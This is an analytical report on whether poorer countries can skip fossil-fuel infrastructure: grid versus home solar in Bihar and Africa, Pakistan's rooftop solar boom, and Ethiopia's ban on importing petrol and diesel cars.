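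Solar panels can still be a very useful stop-gap if the wait for the grid is long. Bihar's villagers waited only a few years because their government spent heavily on the grid and politicians promised everyone a connection. A village in a country that can't afford such spending might use its panels for decades. Burgess and colleagues would rather governments subsidise large low-carbon power plants that feed the grid than household panels. A country could still leapfrog coal this way, but it would have to build the grid.

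### Why more African homes have panels

Burgess and colleagues tried to explain why solar is popular in Africa if villagers prefer the grid. They used surveys of rural households in Niger, Malawi, Ethiopia, Uganda, Mali, Tanzania, Kenya and Nigeria, which together represent about 500 million people. They assumed that these households weigh price and reliability as Biharis do, then adjusted the quality of each electricity source in their model until the model matched the households' choices.

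In Ethiopia, Uganda and Mali, households got more surplus from solar than from the grid. In Tanzania and Kenya, solar was worth about half as much as the grid, and the grid dominated as it did in Bihar only in Nigeria. The main differences from Bihar were in supply. Rural Africans paid an average of about 197 rupees a month for grid power, adjusted for purchasing power, compared with 72 in Bihar, and many places had no grid. In a simulation that gave every village a grid connection at Bihar's price, Mali, Tanzania, Kenya and Nigeria all resembled Bihar, with a surplus of around 2,000 rupees a year that came mostly from the grid. In the other four countries the surplus stayed low, mainly because people were too poor to use much electricity.

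Burgess and colleagues conclude that supply, not tastes, explains the difference between Africa and Bihar. Their case for supply is more convincing than their case against tastes. If Kenyans simply liked solar more than Biharis do, this would appear in the model as better solar in Kenya. The researchers also had African solar prices only for Uganda and Malawi, so they estimated the rest from a trend. Still, the survey results can be explained without a special African preference for solar, since people with an expensive grid, or none, bought what they could get.

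### What a few watts can do

Surplus measures what people would pay for something, not whether it makes them less poor. *Does basic energy access generate socioeconomic benefits?* (Aklin, Bayer and colleagues, 2017) looked for wider effects with a randomised trial in 81 small communities without a grid in neighbouring Uttar Pradesh. In 50 of them, the company Mera Gao Power offered a microgrid for 100 rupees a month if at least ten households signed up. Subscribers got two LED lights and phone charging for five hours a day. The company installed microgrids in 21 communities. About 14 percent of the households offered a connection were subscribing after six months, and 10 percent after a year.

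Where the company installed a microgrid, households spent 47 to 49 rupees a month less on kerosene from private sellers but kept buying the government's subsidised ration. The saving was less than half of the subscription fee, so subscribers were probably paying more in total for better light. Aklin and colleagues found no sign that people started more businesses, that women worked longer hours or that children studied more by electric light, and these estimates were fairly precise. The results on savings and household spending were too noisy to rule out sizeable gains. A year is a short time in which to start a business, but two bulbs and a phone charger wouldn't power many businesses even over a longer period. Aklin and colleagues suggest that larger systems might do more, at a much higher cost.

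*Appliance Ownership and Aspirations among Electric Grid and Home Solar Households* (Lee, Miguel and Wolfram, 2016) reports on a 2014 survey of 2,504 rural households in western Kenya, which covered the appliances they owned and the ones they wanted next. The most popular solar home system cost over $200 and had an 8-watt panel, two bulbs, a torch, a radio and phone chargers. Families with solar were better educated and had more land than families who relied on kerosene, yet they owned few additional appliances. Among solar users, 37 percent wanted to buy a television next, 26 percent an iron and 24 percent a refrigerator. Three-quarters of solar users had bought kerosene in the past week. So had two-thirds of the households on the grid, perhaps partly because of blackouts.

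This is a survey, not an experiment, so it can't show how solar affected the people who bought it. But it does show that they wanted far more power than an 8-watt panel provides. An electric iron, for example, needs 1,000 to 1,500 watts.

In *Three Reasons Why ‘Real’ Electricity Still Comes From the Grid*, Wolfram used the survey to argue that a solar home system is nothing like a mobile phone. A mobile phone has at least one advantage over a landline, its portability, whereas a home solar system provides only a small part of what the grid does. The grid also lets neighbours share capacity. They rarely iron at the same moment, so a village needs far less capacity than it would if every appliance ran at once, but a family with its own panel must pay for enough to cover its own peak. Wolfram prefers to call home solar an incremental step up the energy ladder. She cites a survey in Tanzania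 in which nearly 90 percent of households with off-grid power still wanted a grid connection.

Wolfram had made a broader case in an earlier post, which the Center for Global Development's *All Technology Leapfrogging Is Not the Same (Why Phones ≠ Energy)* (2014) summarises. She argued from quality, the benefits of a network, and cost, and thought it unfair to insist that people without electricity take the expensive, zero-carbon kind. The cost argument depended on prices at the time, but the argument about sharing capacity across a network does not. Lee and colleagues added that home solar would do little for the climate in Kenya, where about 64 percent of generating capacity used no fossil fuel. The climate case for solar is stronger in Bihar, which uses coal.

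### The grid can disappoint too

Villages that get a power line may make little use of it. In *Adoption of Electricity in Rural Rwanda 10 Years after Connection*, Masselus, Ankel-Peters and colleagues (2025) followed 41 communities that had received the grid up to a decade earlier. Nearly half of the households were still unconnected, and those with a connection used little electricity and no more than they had before. The researchers think such lines would be hard to justify on economic grounds, and that fairness may be the better argument for them. Ankel-Peters, Bensch and colleagues (2025) reviewed the costs and effects of rural energy programmes in sub-Saharan Africa in *Cost-effectiveness of rural energy access strategies*, and judged stand-alone solar the more cost-effective way to electrify these areas.

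This doesn't contradict the Bihar results as much as it seems to. Burgess and colleagues measured what households would pay for the grid, not the full cost of supplying it. A family can prefer the grid to a panel and still value it at less than the line costs. Burgess and colleagues' African results also imply that the grid would, for now, be worth little in the poorest countries. *Demand for Off-Grid Solar Electricity* (Grimm, Lenz and colleagues, 2019) found that rural Rwandans would spend a substantial part of their budgets on solar, but not enough to cover its cost. Both the grid and solar therefore need subsidies, but a panel needs a much smaller one than a grid connection.

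However, home systems may limit a village in the long run. SDSN, a research network under the United Nations, argues in a brief that they rely too heavily on batteries to scale up to electric cooking or large machines. If a whole area depends on them, businesses such as grain mills have to run their equipment on expensive diesel.

### Have cheaper panels and batteries changed the answer?

The systems in these studies are about a decade old. Kilpatrick and Tonui (2026) argue in *Africa’s Energy Future Needs More Than ‘Trickle-Down Electronomics’* that small systems are much better now. Battery prices have fallen by more than 90 percent since 2010, and the lithium-ion batteries that now dominate the market can last eight to ten years. They add that three-quarters of rural households on Ethiopia's grid use only the most basic appliances, which a small solar system could run. Both work for GOGLA,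 the off-grid solar industry's association, so they have an interest in promoting these systems, but the fall in prices is not disputed. Walter, Butler-Sloss and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The electric fast track for emerging markets* that solar now needs less upfront capital than fossil fuels, whereas a decade ago it needed up to five times as much.

Burgess and colleagues partly anticipated this by simulating a 50 percent cut in the price of off-grid solar. Because demand was so sensitive to price, the share of households using it rose from 21 to 47 percent. But household surplus rose by only about 17 percent, because most new users would not pay much for it. When they then simulated extending the grid to every village and keeping it on all evening, the surplus more than doubled.

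But the simulation makes the same small system cheaper rather than giving a household a larger one for the same money. The researchers had little choice but to hold the power and quality of each source fixed, since their experiment varied only the price. They note that Biharis could have bought bigger solar systems and chose very small ones, which could equally mean that people didn't care much about extra watts or that extra watts cost too much in 2014. The model also allows each household only one source. That was reasonable in Bihar, where 1.4 percent of households had more than one, but it leaves out households that run a fan on grid power by day and use a battery when the grid fails in the evening.

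The Bihar results are good evidence that people with little money readily drop a 25-watt service and want more power as they get richer. The results can't show whether that power must come through a wire. Lower prices may not help the poorest much, at least for a while. According to the Global Energy Alliance's *Structuring For The Last Mile* (2026), solar companies in Africa have struggled to grow and now focus on customers who use and spend more, leaving rural communities behind.

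In 2016, Lee and colleagues thought households were unlikely to leapfrog the grid unless high-wattage systems became dramatically cheaper. Panels and batteries have since become much cheaper, and people in Pakistan and parts of Africa have begun to buy far larger systems than any in these studies.

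## Rooftop solar in Pakistan and across Africa

Pakistani households with solar panels have about 2.4 kilowatts of capacity on average, at least sixty times what a microgrid customer in Bihar could draw. Families, farmers and firms installed most of Pakistan's panels between 2023 and 2025, largely with their own money. The government had neither banned fossil fuels nor planned the boom. A smaller boom, relative to population, has since begun in much of Africa. Both show what people do when they can afford a useful amount of solar power.

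### Why Pakistanis bought panels

Grid electricity in Pakistan was expensive and unreliable. A report covered by pv magazine (2026) attributes the rising prices to capacity payments, which private power companies receive for keeping their plants available, whether or not the plants run. Europe's 2022 energy crisis pushed prices up further. Shops, and homes that use too much electricity to qualify for the lowest rates, now pay around 40 Pakistani rupees (about 14 US cents) per kilowatt-hour for grid electricity. *The solarisation of Pakistan's energy economy* (Jones, Imran and colleagues, 2026), the fullest account of the solar boom, puts the cost per kilowatt-hour at about 20 rupees for a home solar system with a medium-sized battery and about 120 for a diesel generator. Jones, Imran and colleagues work for Ember, a British energy think tank, and Renewables First, a Pakistani one.

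Chinese panels were also getting cheaper, and Pakistan's tax rules kept import costs low. Net metering added to solar's appeal, because each unit of surplus power that an owner sent to the grid at midday cancelled the charge for a unit bought in the evening. It probably mattered most to early buyers. By June 2025, net metering covered only 6.8 of the 38 gigawatts (GW) of distributed solar that Renewables First estimates Pakistan had. The other 31 GW belonged to people who had no grid connection or who used the power themselves without selling any.

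Some policies did push people away from fossil fuels. The International Monetary Fund required Pakistan to put levies on the gas that factories burned to generate their own electricity. The levies were meant to move factories onto the grid, but many bought solar panels instead, and others cut production. Farmers could get subsidies and small loans for solar pumps. Still, most buyers seem to have wanted cheaper power that stayed on during the day.

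### How much solar there is

Jones and colleagues estimate that distributed solar in Pakistan produced 15 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in the fiscal year ending in June 2023, and 51 TWh two years later. Its share of the country's electricity generation rose from 10 to 28 percent. Over the same two years, grid output fell by 3 percent, while total electricity use rose by 21 percent and use of other energy by 2 percent.

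Nobody meters most of this solar power, so these figures depend on an estimate of how many panels are in use. Chinese customs data show that 47 GW of panels had left for Pakistan by June 2025, which is roughly the most that Pakistanis could have installed. Transition Zero, a research group, estimated 27.5 GW by scaling up from a small number of detailed satellite images. The Policy Research Institute for Equitable Development estimated 33 GW by scaling up from interviews with 5,300 households and businesses. Renewables First estimated 38 GW using all three sources, along with field data, talks with people in the market and official statistics. This is higher than either attempt to count panels directly, so it could well be too high.

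To turn capacity into electricity, Renewables First multiplied it by a capacity factor, which is a panel's average output as a share of its maximum. The calculation appears to run as follows:

- 38 GW × 8,760 hours in a year × 16.71% = 55.6 TWh
- less 10% of the output of the 31 GW outside net metering, whose owners can't always use what they generate = 51 TWh

This calculation assumes that all 38 GW ran for the whole of fiscal year 2025, but many of the panels were installed during that year. Pakistan had about 11 GW in June 2023. If people installed the rest at a steady pace, capacity averaged about 31 GW over the fiscal year, which would produce around 42 TWh. Total electricity use would then have grown by about 15 percent, not 21. The 51 TWh is better understood as what the panels in place in June 2025 could produce in a full year.

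Ember has also put Pakistan's 2025 solar output at only 36.6 TWh. A lower capacity estimate could explain the whole difference, since the same calculation with Transition Zero's 27.5 GW gives about 37 TWh. Even on the low figure, solar output more than doubled in about two years.

The boom has continued. A newer Renewables First report, which pv magazine (2026) covered in May, puts installed capacity at 51 GW by March 2026, with imports at 54 GW. That would mean installed capacity grew by 13 GW in nine months while imports grew by only about 7 GW. Either installers used panels they already had in stock, or the earlier estimate was too low.

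### What Pakistan skipped

Pakistan already had a grid and fossil-fuel power stations, so it didn't skip either. It had more power stations than it could use. An article reposted by Riphah International University puts the system's capacity at about 36.4 GW and its peak demand at around 25 GW.

This weakens one of the main arguments in Jones and colleagues' report, that no other source could have met the new demand in time. They point out that a coal plant at Jamshoro took twelve years to build and a gas plant at Nandipur eight. That is a good argument for a country short of power stations, but Pakistan's problem was more that power from its existing stations cost too much and often didn't arrive. Jones and colleagues also note that the 27 GW of solar installed in two years equals the capacity of all the coal, gas and oil plants now operating in Pakistan. But a Pakistani panel produces about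 a sixth of its maximum on average, so 27 GW of panels supply about as much electricity over a year as 4.5 GW of plants running non-stop.

It is also unclear how much fossil energy the panels replaced. Jones and colleagues' figures differ a lot between sectors.

| Sector | Solar output, fiscal 2023 to 2025 | Change in total electricity use | Change in grid electricity use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes | 7 to 23 TWh | +32% | +6% |
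| Industry | 4 to 13 TWh | +22% | −6% |
| Farms | 3 to 11 TWh | +34% | −38% |
| Shops and offices | 1 to 4 TWh | +39% | +8% |

Homes added more solar than any other sector, yet they also bought slightly more electricity from the grid. Their owners were mostly using electricity they couldn't afford or get before, especially for cooling. Many families buy panels partly to run an air conditioner, which would cost too much on grid power. This is a real gain in a hot country where energy use per person is less than a quarter of the world average. But it doesn't save much fuel if most of these families would otherwise have gone without the extra electricity.

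Jones and colleagues count most of the extra solar power on farms as new electricity demand, but much of it runs pumps that used to burn diesel. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of diesel-powered tubewells, which pump groundwater, fell from 1.20 million to 0.48 million, while solar pumps went from almost none to 61 percent of the total. Jones and colleagues infer that this saves 1.9 billion litres of diesel a year. Their estimate can't be checked against official statistics, which include farm diesel under transport, where oil use rose by 7 percent in two years. Solar also made pumping cheaper. The total number of tubewells rose by 16 percent, and farmers may be draining groundwater faster than before.

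Much of the decline in factories' fossil fuel use came before the solar boom. Industrial coal use fell by 62 percent and gas use by 25 percent between fiscal years 2021 and 2023. Textile mills have since bought panels eagerly, partly because foreign customers want goods made with lower emissions. Cement makers can run some of their equipment on solar, but their kilns still burn conventional fuels to reach the temperatures they need.

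Heating and cooking have barely changed. Households use about as much piped and bottled gas in total as before, and they get twice as much energy from firewood, dung and crop waste as from gas and electricity combined. An electric hob costs only about $20, so price alone probably doesn't explain why households still cook with these fuels. Families also cook in the evening, when their panels produce nothing. Almost all transport still runs on oil and gas, though electric motorbikes and rickshaws are beginning to sell.

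Renewables First makes the stronger claim that solar replaced grid power, causing grid sales to fall from 125 TWh in fiscal year 2022 to 111 TWh in 2025. But most of the decline in output from Pakistan's large power plants, which peaked at 154 TWh, had already happened by 2023, before most of the panels arrived. High prices and the slump in industry probably explain much of that earlier decline.

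The clearest national saving is on imported fuel. Jones and colleagues estimate that solar had saved Pakistan more than $12 billion in oil and gas imports by February 2026. The following month, fighting disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which carries much of the world's oil and gas. The government had to bring back planned evening power cuts, but solar largely met demand during the day.

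Most solar owners therefore still need the grid. A household would have to spend more on batteries than on panels to have solar power around the clock. Pakistan's experience roughly fits Thurber's scoring, since solar matches or beats the grid at noon but can't replace it at night. Villagers in Bihar gave up small solar systems for cheap grid power. Grid power in Pakistan is expensive, so many people there kept their connection but bought less from it.

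### Who could pay, and who was left with the bill

About 7 million of Pakistan's 40 million households have solar. Nearly three-quarters of them are in the countryside, where the grid is least reliable, so solar has spread beyond rich people in cities. But the buyers are mostly better off than their neighbours, because solar has to be paid for upfront. Renewables First's *Customer Owned Renewable Electrification (CORE) Finance Mapping* (2026) finds that formal loans covered just 3.4 percent of the $14 billion that Pakistanis had spent on distributed solar. Most of that lending went to industry and farms, so families had to rely on savings or informal borrowing.

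People who couldn't buy panels may end up paying more for the grid. The cost of keeping power plants available doesn't fall when customers buy less, so utilities have to recover it from fewer units of electricity. According to an opinion piece in Dialogue Earth, this raises prices for the remaining customers, which gives more of them a reason to leave the grid.

This effect has been fairly small. Capacity payments were about 1.81 trillion rupees in fiscal year 2025, or about 16.3 rupees per kilowatt-hour when spread over the 111 TWh that the grid sold. If sales had stayed at 125 TWh, the figure would have been 14.5 rupees. So even if solar caused the whole fall in sales, it added less than 2 rupees per kilowatt-hour, compared with the 40 or so that shops and heavier household users pay. The burden on poorer customers could be somewhat heavier, because the customers who left had been paying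 higher rates that helped subsidise everyone else.

Researchers at the Pakistan Institute of Development Economics estimate a much smaller increase of 0.1 to 0.5 rupees per kilowatt-hour, according to the news agency INP. Their estimate is for the effect of net metering, which covers less than a fifth of distributed solar. They also want the utilities to reduce their losses. In fiscal year 2025 the distribution companies lost an average of 17.55 percent of their electricity in transmission and distribution, well above what the regulator allows.

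In February 2026 the regulator replaced net metering with net billing. Utilities now pay solar owners the average price at which they buy energy, instead of crediting them at the much higher retail price. The Payne Institute's *Pakistan's Solar Surge* cites government projections that solar owners will still shift about 545 billion rupees of costs onto others by fiscal year 2034. The new rule may also backfire, because lower payments for surplus power give families more reason to store it in batteries and buy even less from the grid in the evening.

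A country that had skipped fossil fuels would have no underused fossil fuel plants to pay for. Much of Pakistan's coal fleet is only five to ten years old, and the Carbon Trust notes that it runs well below capacity, still receives capacity payments and carries debt to China. Pakistanis are now paying for solar on top of the fossil fuel plants. But many of them could manage with panels and a small battery only because those plants supplied power in the evenings.

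### The African boom in proportion

In August 2026, Ember and the African Tech Futures Lab published *The take-off in African solar that official statistics can't yet see*. They expect Africans to install 17 GW of solar in 2026, up from 12 GW in 2025. Small distributed systems, mostly on rooftops, made up about three-quarters of the 26 GW that Africa added in the three years to 2025. Pakistan, with roughly a sixth of Africa's population, added about as much in two years.

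Ember assumes a capacity factor of 15 percent, which it considers cautious. At that rate, 17 GW of solar generates about 22 TWh a year (17 GW × 8,760 hours × 15%). Ember's figure is 23 TWh, presumably because it rounded differently. Africa generated 982 TWh in 2024, so one record year of solar installations adds about 2.3 percent. TaiyangNews' *Africa Solar Installations Set To Hit Record 17 GW In 2026* (2026) misprints this as 23 percent.

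Even so, the addition roughly equals the average annual growth in Africa's electricity demand over the past decade, according to Fazal (2026) in *Africa Solar Installations to Surge 45% to Record 17 GW in 2026*. New solar could therefore cover most of the growth, at least during the day, without any existing power stations closing.

The continental average also doesn't show how much solar could add to very small electricity systems. The panels that Ember expects Sierra Leone to install in 2026 could produce 97 percent as much electricity as its grid now generates. The figure is 24 percent for Togo and 21 percent each for Somalia and Djibouti. Sierra Leone looks much more like a candidate for leapfrogging than Pakistan does, because it has few power stations to leave idle. In August 2026 it got its first national-scale grid power project in nearly ten years, and New Energy World's *Start-up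 of solar-plus-battery facility supports grid power expansion in Sierra Leone* (2026) reports that this project is also solar, with batteries.

Ember's earlier analysis, *The first evidence of a take-off in solar in Africa*, warned that percentages like this 97 percent may be too high, because official totals leave out diesel generators, which supply a lot of power in many countries. A tiny grid would also still be small after almost doubling its output. A forecast for one country assumes that panels stay in the country that first imports them. Ember thinks gaps in trade data may lead it to underestimate some landlocked countries, which suggests it could be overestimating some of their coastal neighbours.

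### Panels shipped and panels installed

Ember bases its African figures on Chinese customs records. It assumes that about 73 percent of exported panels are eventually installed, after an average delay of six months. China shipped 23 GW of panels to Africa in the year to June 2026, so about 17 GW of those would eventually be installed.

Official counts are much lower. Down To Earth (2026) reports that estimates of new solar in 2025 were 12 GW from Ember, 6.2 GW from the International Energy Agency (IEA) and 4.6 GW from the International Renewable Energy Agency. Only twelve African countries publish figures for distributed solar. Owners often install it informally and have little reason to register it. Tunisia and South Africa, which have better-established permit systems, miss a much smaller share of installations.

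In November 2026, the IEA published a newer estimate of about 10 GW for installations reported in 2025, much closer to Ember's figure, compared with 26 GW of imported solar equipment. Since 2020, the gap between imports and recorded installations has grown to about 35 GW, according to allAfrica's *Africa's Solar Boom Shifts From Mega-Projects to Small-Scale Systems* (2026). Satellite images showed over 50 percent more capacity in large solar farms than official records did, and suggested that Johannesburg had about 60 percent more rooftop solar than the city's official figure. Correcting for the missing solar farms still leaves nearly 30 GW unexplained.

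Some of the missing equipment was not destined for African roofs. EconoTimes' *Africa’s Solar Imports Outpace Official Additions as Distributed Power Expands* (2026) reports that about 15 percent of the imports were solar cells, which factories assemble into panels, and that Africa exported almost 6 GW of panels in 2025, mostly to the United States. If these two amounts don't overlap, subtracting them from the 26 GW leaves about 16 GW. If some panels were also still in warehouses or on lorries, Ember's 12 GW looks reasonable. But that figure is a modelled estimate of what probably happened to the shipments, and governments that plan power stations around it could be wrong by several gigawatts.

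### What African solar adds and replaces

*Africa Solar Capacity to Grow Sixfold by 2035* (Kizhakedath, 2026) reports an IEA forecast that much of the solar capacity added over the next decade will serve people who already have electricity. Many existing home systems are smaller than 10 watts, enough for a few lights and a phone. The rooftop boom and the effort to reach people without power are therefore largely separate, even though both are called distributed solar.

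Of the fossil fuels used in Africa, solar could most easily replace the petrol and diesel burned in small generators. In sub-Saharan Africa, these generators use about 290,000 barrels of oil products a day, nearly 15 percent of the region's consumption. The IEA estimates that electricity from a solar home system costs about half as much as electricity from a generator. In Nigeria, as in Pakistan, a change in fuel prices helped solar spread. The government ended its petrol subsidy in 2023, which made generators much more expensive to run while the grid kept collapsing.

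African countries are adding solar without giving up fossil fuels. Investors are still funding new oil and gas projects in Mozambique, Namibia, Senegal and Uganda, with much of the output meant for export. The IEA expects solar to make up nearly 40 percent of Africa's generating capacity by 2035 but to supply less than 20 percent of its electricity.

African utilities could also face Pakistan's problem, with less money to absorb it. The Energy for Growth Hub describes concerns that distributed solar will destabilise already weak utilities and shift grid costs onto other customers. In BusinessTech's *South Africa is still the solar king, but its crown is slipping* (2026), Joel Nana of the African Tech Futures Lab calls the transition "chaotic and disruptive". He wants governments to start responding to it because it looks nothing like the orderly change in their national plans.

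### Relying on Chinese panels

Pakistan and Africa have become large customers of China's solar industry. About 94 percent of the panels that Africans install come from China, where factories run partly on coal power. Ember expects African panel-making capacity to reach about 3.5 GW in 2026, four times the previous level, with most of the output going abroad.

Prices were low partly because Chinese manufacturers had built too many factories, and panels sold for as little as 7 to 9 cents per watt. The Payne Institute's *Africa’s Solar Inflection Point* describes how the Chinese government then restricted new capacity and ordered production cuts. In September 2025 alone, the price of polysilicon, the main raw material, rose by 48 percent. African buyers had no say in these changes, and those who had waited may have missed the cheapest panels.

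Dependence on panels is still easier to live with than dependence on fuel. Ember estimates that a year's imports of Chinese panels into Africa cost about $2.4 billion, and that generating the same electricity with diesel would cost about that much every three months. The comparison leaves out batteries, wiring and labour, but panels last for decades, while diesel has to be bought again every year. If China stopped selling panels, new installations would slow sharply, but existing ones would keep working. Batteries wear out sooner, so households that rely on them at night would have to buy new ones after perhaps ten years.

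## Ethiopia's ban on importing petrol and diesel cars

Pakistanis took up solar power without a ban on fossil fuels, but in 2024 Ethiopia became the first country to ban imports of petrol and diesel cars, while still allowing electric ones. Ethiopia imports nearly all its cars, so this was close to a ban on selling new petrol and diesel cars. The case is useful for thinking about a ban on general AI because the government took one technology off the market and left people to manage with another.

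### What the government banned

The transport minister, Alemu Sime, announced on 30 January 2024 that "automobiles cannot enter Ethiopia unless they are electric ones", according to Autocar India's *Ethiopia bans import of petrol, diesel cars* (2024). The legal database entry *Electric Vehicle Import Mandate and ICE Vehicle Ban*, from Climate Change Laws of the World, dates the announcement a day earlier and has no copy of the legal text. Later orders to customs officials show the ban's scope more clearly. Addis Insight's *Ministry of Finance Greenlights Entry of Fuel Vehicles Stuck at Djibouti* (2024) describes an October 2024 order that applied the ban to tariff heading 87.03, the customs category for passenger cars, which left out lorries and buses. The order also set terms for clearing cars that had been waiting in port for months.

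The government then widened the ban. In August 2024 it barred embassies from importing petrol or diesel vehicles (Musau, 2024, *Ethiopia bans import of fuel-powered vehicles by foreign missions in EV push*). For over a year, companies could still import petrol cars in parts and assemble them locally. In 2025 the industry ministry banned this for cars, three-wheelers and motorcycles, but exempted hybrids and ambulances (CleanTechnica, 2025, *Ethiopia Updates ICE Vehicle Import Ban*). Investors warned that a sudden switch could cost thousands of jobs (The Reporter, 2025). The government has also extended the ban to lorries, according to APA News' *Eye on climate change fuel powered trucks banned in Ethiopia*.

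Before the ban, in September 2022, the finance ministry exempted electric vehicles from value added tax, excise and surtax, according to FBC's *Ministry of Finance announces low tax reform to encourage electric vehicles* (2022). IEA's *Tax reform for electric vehicles* lists the remaining customs duty as 15 percent on finished cars, 5 percent on partly assembled ones and zero on full kits. In 2024 the government raised the duty on finished cars to 20 percent, apparently to encourage local assembly.

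Petrol cars had carried excise of up to 100 percent, value added tax of 15 percent, a 10 percent surtax and a 3 percent withholding tax, according to Addis Insight's *Ethiopian Government Raises Customs Duty on Imported Electric Vehicles* (2024). Even if each tax applied only to the import price, the taxes on a $10,000 petrol car could reach $12,800 before customs duty. The duty on a $10,000 electric car is now $2,000. Petrol cars were at a large disadvantage well before the ban, so it is hard to tell how much effect the ban itself had.

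### Fuel bills, dollars and dams

Ethiopia spends about $6 billion a year on imported oil and earns only about $10 billion from exporting goods, according to transport ministry figures cited in 刘's *走笔天下丨东非高原上的绿色自救与突围* (2026). Other estimates of the fuel bill are nearer $5 billion. Either way, fuel takes up much of the foreign currency the country needs for other imports. The government had also spent billions of dollars over a decade keeping petrol cheap, and in 2023 it defaulted on its bonds. The Star's *EV sales boom in Ethiopia* (2026), a Bloomberg report, concludes that these pressures did more than climate ambitions to produce the ban.

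Official statements mention the climate, and the foreign ministry's note to embassies gave it as the main reason for the ban. But when Alemu announced the ban, he cited the shortage of foreign currency to buy petrol. The climate benefit per car is unusually large because about 97 percent of Ethiopia's electricity comes from hydropower, though the total benefit is small because Ethiopians own so few cars.

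The Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam, which opened in 2025, should roughly double Ethiopia's electricity supply. CleanTechnica expects it to generate about 15,500 gigawatt-hours a year. If Ethiopia had 140,000 electric vehicles and each used 3,000 kilowatt-hours a year, enough to drive a car about 15,000 kilometres, they would need 420 gigawatt-hours, or less than 3 percent of the dam's expected output. Ethiopia can easily generate enough power for its electric cars, but delivering it is harder because blackouts are common and almost half the population has no electricity.

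The ban was unlikely to cut the fuel bill quickly, because it let people keep their petrol cars and at first did not cover lorries. Addis Fortune (2025) reports that the government has since also tried to discourage people from driving petrol cars, with value added tax and excise on fuel and a new tax on existing petrol and diesel vehicles.

### How many electric vehicles there are

Ethiopia's transport ministry counted more than 100,000 electric vehicles by the summer of 2024, according to Condia. A year later the ministry still gave the figure as 100,000, while its officials privately gave figures from 70,000 to 120,000, according to *Ethiopia's EV Pivot* (Tariq and Mutiso, 2025). The US International Trade Administration put the number closer to 30,000. In June 2026 the state electricity company said there were more than 140,000, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia's electricity provider commissions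 EV charging center amid state-driven push for e-mobility* (2026).

Import figures offer a rough check. Developments Today's *Ethiopia's EV Bet Is Becoming One of Africa's Most Important Clean-Transport Experiments* reports that Ethiopia imported 44,358 electric vehicles from China in 2025, more than double the 2024 total. The government says that less than 1 percent of vehicles were electric before the ban, and the highest count of the whole fleet is 1.7 million. This gives:

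- before the ban: at most 17,000
- imports from China in 2024: at most about 22,000
- imports from China in 2025: about 44,000
- total at the end of 2025: at most about 83,000

The sum leaves out vehicles from other countries and perhaps some that local plants assembled from kits, so the true number could be higher. But it makes a figure of 100,000 in the summer of 2024 very hard to believe, and it fits the American estimate for that year much better. It also suggests that roughly 5 percent of Ethiopia's vehicles were electric by the end of 2025, close to the government's figure of nearly 6 percent.

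The best figure for cars alone, from an official energy report, is about 15,000 electric cars out of 320,000 in 2024. *New Data Puts Ethiopia Among Global EV Leaders* (Mutiso and Tariq, 2026) reports that this share of nearly 5 percent is level with the world average and ahead of the United States. South Africa, a much bigger car market, had about 3,500 electric cars. So even on cautious figures, one of the world's poorest countries has moved to electric cars unusually fast.

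### Who can buy one, and where they can charge it

For middle-class buyers in Addis Ababa, the capital, a new electric car can cost less than a used petrol car once did. In early 2026 a showroom there was selling a small BYD hatchback for 3.6 million birr, or about $23,000. Before the ban, a second-hand Suzuki petrol saloon cost more than 4.2 million birr, according to The Star. High taxes and a shortage of foreign currency had made petrol cars so scarce that used ones often rose in value. Banks are also more willing to lend for a new electric car, because a new car is better security than an old one.

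Most Ethiopians could afford neither a petrol car nor an electric one. Nearly 40 percent live on less than $3 a day, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Ethiopians dream of an electric car future* (2025). Electric cars make the most financial sense for people who drive all day. *Ethiopia goes electric following gas car ban* (Kuebler and Wegayehu, 2026) describes a taxi driver who used to spend 40,000 to 50,000 birr a month on petrol and now spends at most 5,000 on charging. At that rate, the fuel savings would cover the price of a €17,000 car in six to eight years. Electric car owners also avoided the petrol queues, which lasted more than a day in Addis Ababa when war disrupted oil shipments in 2026.

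Almost all the electric cars are in the capital, Addis Ababa, which also has 95 percent of new car registrations. A public directory lists 13 charging stations nationwide, while a state minister has said there are 500 chargers, mostly in Addis Ababa. For *Ambizioni elettriche*, Munzinger (2026) visited Bahir Dar, a northwestern city of about 500,000 people, which had five charging posts and no BYD dealer. A local driver told him the city had forty electric cars. The driver knew this because a wedding party had recently hired them all. He had bought his own in Addis Ababa for more than a petrol car would have cost, and he charges it at home.

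Repairs are harder to assess. Electric cars need less routine maintenance, and one taxi driver gave up her old petrol car partly because of the cost of spare parts. But in 2024 CleanTechnica reported complaints about too few service centres and trained technicians. BYD has since found a local partner to supply parts. Drivers in Addis Ababa can probably get their cars fixed, but drivers in small towns may have to send theirs to the capital.

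### Buses and lorries

Most Ethiopians will never own a car, so buses and lorries matter more to them. The capital's government has bought 100 large electric buses and 150 electric minibuses from a local firm that assembles them from Chinese parts. It also plans to electrify the 8,000 to 10,000 shared minibus taxis that carry over two-thirds of the city's passengers.

Lorries are further behind. On the site of a new airport near the capital, a Chinese contractor runs 90 electric heavy lorries that cost about an eighth as much to operate as diesel ones, 刘 reports. They can go 220 kilometres on a charge, which is plenty for moving earth around a building site but much too little for the road to the port of Djibouti without chargers on the way. That road carries about 95 percent of Ethiopia's foreign trade. The state electricity company plans to install chargers along it, according to Capital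 Newspaper's *Ethiopia to electrify strategic Djibouti Trade Corridor with Multi-Million-Dollar EV Infrastructure Plan* (October 2026). If a ban on diesel lorries took full effect before the chargers were ready, the cost of moving goods could rise for everyone, including people who do not buy cars.

### A faster change, or fewer cars?

The ban may only have sped up a change that was coming anyway. Ethiopia had cheap hydropower, expensive petrol and a tax system that favoured electric cars, just as Chinese manufacturers began to sell good ones cheaply. Mutiso and Tariq think the boom is partly a rebound, as people who had wanted a car for years could finally get one. Electric car sales are also growing in countries without a ban. South Africans bought 2,360 in the first seven months of 2026, compared with 1,257 in all of 2024, though that is still far fewer than in Ethiopia.

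The ban can also be read as denying cars to people who could have bought a petrol one but can't afford or charge an electric one. In 2023, used petrol and diesel cars made up 85 percent of Ethiopia's vehicle imports. Many of those already on the road were over twenty years old and had come from the Gulf. For a trader in a town with no chargers and frequent blackouts, a car like that may have been the only practical choice.

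The most useful evidence would be total car registrations per year in each region, before and after the ban. The second reading would look weak if registrations kept growing outside Addis Ababa, and strong if electric cars multiplied in the capital while total registrations fell elsewhere. The inflation-adjusted price of the cheapest usable car and a survey of people who wanted a car but went without would also help. Nobody seems to have published any of these.

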